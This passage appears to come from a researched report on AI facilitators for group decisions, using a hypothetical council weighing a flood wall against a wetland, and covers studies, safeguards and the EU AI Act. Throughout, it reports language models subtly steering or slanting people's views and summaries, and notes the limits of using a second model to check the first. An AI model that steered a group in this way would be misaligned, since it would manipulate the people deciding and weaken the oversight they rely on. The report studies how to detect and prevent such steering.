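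The overview also covers decision rules for recommending an option when none dominates. Under a rule that minimises the largest possible loss, the council would build the wall, because it could lose at most 17.5 points by building the wall and 22.5 by building the wetland. Other reasonable rules can lead to different recommendations, so a facilitator who chooses the rule after seeing the scores may be choosing the outcome.

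A sensitivity check shows when a small amount of steering could have changed the outcome, but only for factors in the model. It does not prevent steering by itself.

### Human and automated moderators

The trained moderators in Tanzania are still the best example of human facilitators who had no detectable influence on people's opinions. The Finnish Citizens' Parliament, the trial that Lindell and colleagues describe, compared human and automated moderation. The organisers invited a random sample of 30,000 Finns, and the 671 who took part discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes.

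One experiment randomly assigned people to groups of about ten that met face to face with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on an online platform with automated moderation. All participants received briefing materials, could question experts, and completed opinion surveys before and after the discussions.

Opinions moved in the same direction under all three formats and became less polarised. The size of the changes differed slightly, but Kaisa Herne and Kimmo Grönlund, two of the researchers, conclude that the format did not affect the outcomes overall. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that support grew for legalising cannabis and for a trial of permitting drug use, but fell for moderating fuel tax and for lifting the duty on diesel. Herne calls the results particularly promising because automated moderation costs considerably less.

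In the Finnish trial, people with human moderators moved the same way as people with the automated moderator, so the automated moderator probably did not have a large slant of its own. Smaller differences are harder to rule out. With about 224 people per format, a comparison of two formats has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations. Adjusting for earlier opinions would make smaller differences detectable, while similarity among people in the same group would have the opposite effect. The whole Tanzanian event moved opinions by 0.27 to 0.29, so the Finnish trial could have missed a moderator effect nearly that large.

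The moderators also had less power than a council's facilitator would have. Participants gave their final opinions in a survey, so nobody had to combine their weights or announce a group decision. The result is encouraging for automating how a discussion is run, but it provides little evidence about a language model that proposes numbers or writes the conclusion.

### Scripts and instructions

A script can keep a human moderator from volunteering an opinion, but the script itself can favor one side. In the Yale experiment, moderators read out scripted arguments for the long paper. A script's content therefore matters more than whether the moderator has one.

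The same is true of a language model's instructions. Li and colleagues found no systematic steering by an AI told to stay neutral, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models slanted people's posts even when told to preserve their meaning. In another test, Tsirtsis and colleagues added various ideological viewpoints to the start of the instructions, and the slant shifted in predictable directions. For example, the models' slant in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the added viewpoint became more conservative.

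Instructions can change an AI's slant a great deal, but there is no reason to expect a plain request for neutrality to remove it. Adding an opposing viewpoint to cancel the slant would be risky, because an amount that works for one topic could overcorrect on another. A developer would need to test the exact instructions on the type of decision the group faces.

### Disclosure and warnings

Telling people their facilitator is an AI respects their right to know, but it doesn't reveal which way the AI is pushing them. Participants in the charity experiments knew an AI was in the chat, but their decisions may still have shifted.

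Disclosing AI's role can also make people less willing to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with each task randomly attributed to humans or AI. When humans did the task, 47.4% of responses expressed willingness to take part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share expecting good deliberation dropped from 56.9% to 47.5%.

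That would mean about 16% fewer volunteers for a council that recruited residents this way. The respondents only read descriptions, so actual attendance might drop by more or less. The penalty was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI, and of the 761 respondents who had shown no interest in at least one AI task, 45% mentioned distrust or fear. If such people stay away, the meeting loses some of those most likely to challenge its facilitator. Hiding the AI would be a bad solution, but a council could offer people who distrust it a session with a human facilitator.

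A warning goes further than disclosure by telling people to expect bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The model had instructions to persuade them truthfully of the view most economists hold. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who got no warning and by 0.86 points among people who had read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strong warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). People who got it also wrote more and argued more.

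That effect is real, but most of the persuasion remained. If a warning reduced shifts in weights by the same proportion, it would cut a 5-point shift in habitat's weight to 3.6 points, which is still enough to change the flood decision. Warnings that named the opposing party also worked significantly better than a general warning about biases that AI companies try to correct. A notice like "AI can make mistakes" may therefore reduce persuasion very little.

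Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In this experiment, the warning made the model less successful at correcting misconceptions. A councillor who has read that the facilitator favours marshes might dismiss a correct point about the drinking water.

Warnings had no effect in the autocomplete experiments. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman told Scientific American, but "nothing helped". One possible reason for the difference is that people can argue with a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them, while a suggested ending to their own sentence makes no explicit argument for them to dispute.

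Changing how the AI presents its text looks more promising. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that autocomplete influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as static text. A council that wants AI help with writing could keep the AI's text on a separate page and turn off autocomplete where members type their reasons.

### Letting people correct the summary

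Asking people to check an AI's summary may not be enough to catch distortions. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the writers left most of the exaggerated versions of their own opinions unchanged. People are probably even less likely to catch a distortion of what someone else said.

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) object to giving a model the transcripts and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said". Practitioners describe the effect as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. Chwalisz and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator review the model's first draft and that the group then revise it together. They mainly want people to practise deliberating, but revising the draft might also reduce steering, because it requires more attention than approving it. The draft could still anchor the group, as a starting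 set of weights does.

Another approach is to have people vote on the AI's text. The system in *Beyond Moderation* writes consensus statements and has participants vote on them between rounds of discussion. A vote can show that a statement lacks support, though people may vote for a version that flatters them.

The council can reduce the amount it has to check by having ordinary software copy each councillor's number onto the screen, so that the model summarises only the reasons. Each councillor can then read the sentence about their own reasons and correct it before the others see it. The facilitator company could test this by putting deliberate mistakes into practice sessions and counting how many the participants catch.

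### Proposals for AI facilitators

Publishing an AI's instructions is the best supported of the AI-specific proposals. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's slant on abortion to a single guideline only because X had released the instructions. They could also see the effects of the other guidelines. For instance, asking for context and backstory led to more neutral points, while asking for scientific studies led to fewer.

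Publication helps only if somebody runs the tests, and a council's facilitator will attract much less attention than Grok. Similarly, logs protect a decision only if somebody checks them before it becomes final. Readers could find GPT-5 mini's mistake with one participant's numbers in the transcripts from the charity experiments, but only after the group had finished. A council could get most of the benefit by leaving a day between the last discussion and the vote for somebody to check the log.

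A second model could do much of that checking, such as comparing every number in the summary with what people wrote or looking for arguments that the summary left out. It would be less useful for detecting a slant, because models from different companies often lean the same way. If both models tend to make comments about the wetland sound more favourable than they were, the second may approve the first one's summary. A council should therefore not take the second model's approval as evidence that the summary is neutral.

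A human co-facilitator could notice things a transcript leaves out, such as a councillor who has stopped listening. Chwalisz and colleagues propose using AI to send private suggestions to inexperienced human facilitators, which would keep a person in charge of what the group hears. However, the person might accept the AI's suggestions as readily as Röttger's writers accepted AI-written paragraphs, and human facilitators have their own leanings. Researchers would have to compare the combination with an AI alone and a human alone to find out whether it steers less.

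The last proposal is to keep the facilitator from seeing the options' scores. A facilitator who doesn't know that the break-even is 72.5 can't choose examples on either side of it, or end the discussion when the mean reaches 73. Such a facilitator can still help. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, an AI without the candidates' ratings helped more groups agree on the right person.

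Hiding the scores from the facilitator does little to prevent unintended bias. A model biased toward marshes can raise the weight on habitat even if it hasn't predicted that this will favor the wetland, and anyone who has heard of the two options could guess that it would. The facilitator also couldn't tell the council that the result was close, so a separate program would have to calculate the scores and run the sensitivity check. That separation is easy to set up and seems worth having, because the program can apply the same rules whichever option is ahead.

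### What the EU's ban covers

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices*, which adds that authorities must assess each case individually. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, list four conditions that must all hold:

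1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

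Unintended steering can fall under the ban. The guidelines explicitly include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data (citing Carroll and colleagues) or from human feedback, even if the provider didn't intend it. They also note that EU consumer law can treat even accurate information as misleading if its presentation distorts a decision, which is relevant to a facilitator who chooses between the mean and the median to favor one option.

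But most of the steering described so far would probably be legal. The guidelines exclude "minor influence" and lawful persuasion. They also exclude manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. An example number that adds five points to habitat's weight would be hard to fit under the second condition, and someone would still have to show that it impaired the councillors' judgment.

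Oddly, the condition about harm also means that the case against a facilitator can depend on which option it favored. If a facilitator steered a council in an EU country to the wetland in the flood decision, 600 homes would remain unprotected instead of 100, and a flood could cause serious damage to people and property. Steering the council to the wall would lose the town 50 hectares of habitat. The guidelines mainly discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harms to people, so the second case looks much weaker, even if the facilitator shifted the weights by the same amount.

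Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which gives them a reason to test for serious manipulation. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether the Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to test for, prevent or disclose subtler slants. A council that wants protection from a five-point shift would do better to have a contract that requires the supplier to provide the facilitator's instructions, the results of tests on similar decisions, and notice of any change to the model.
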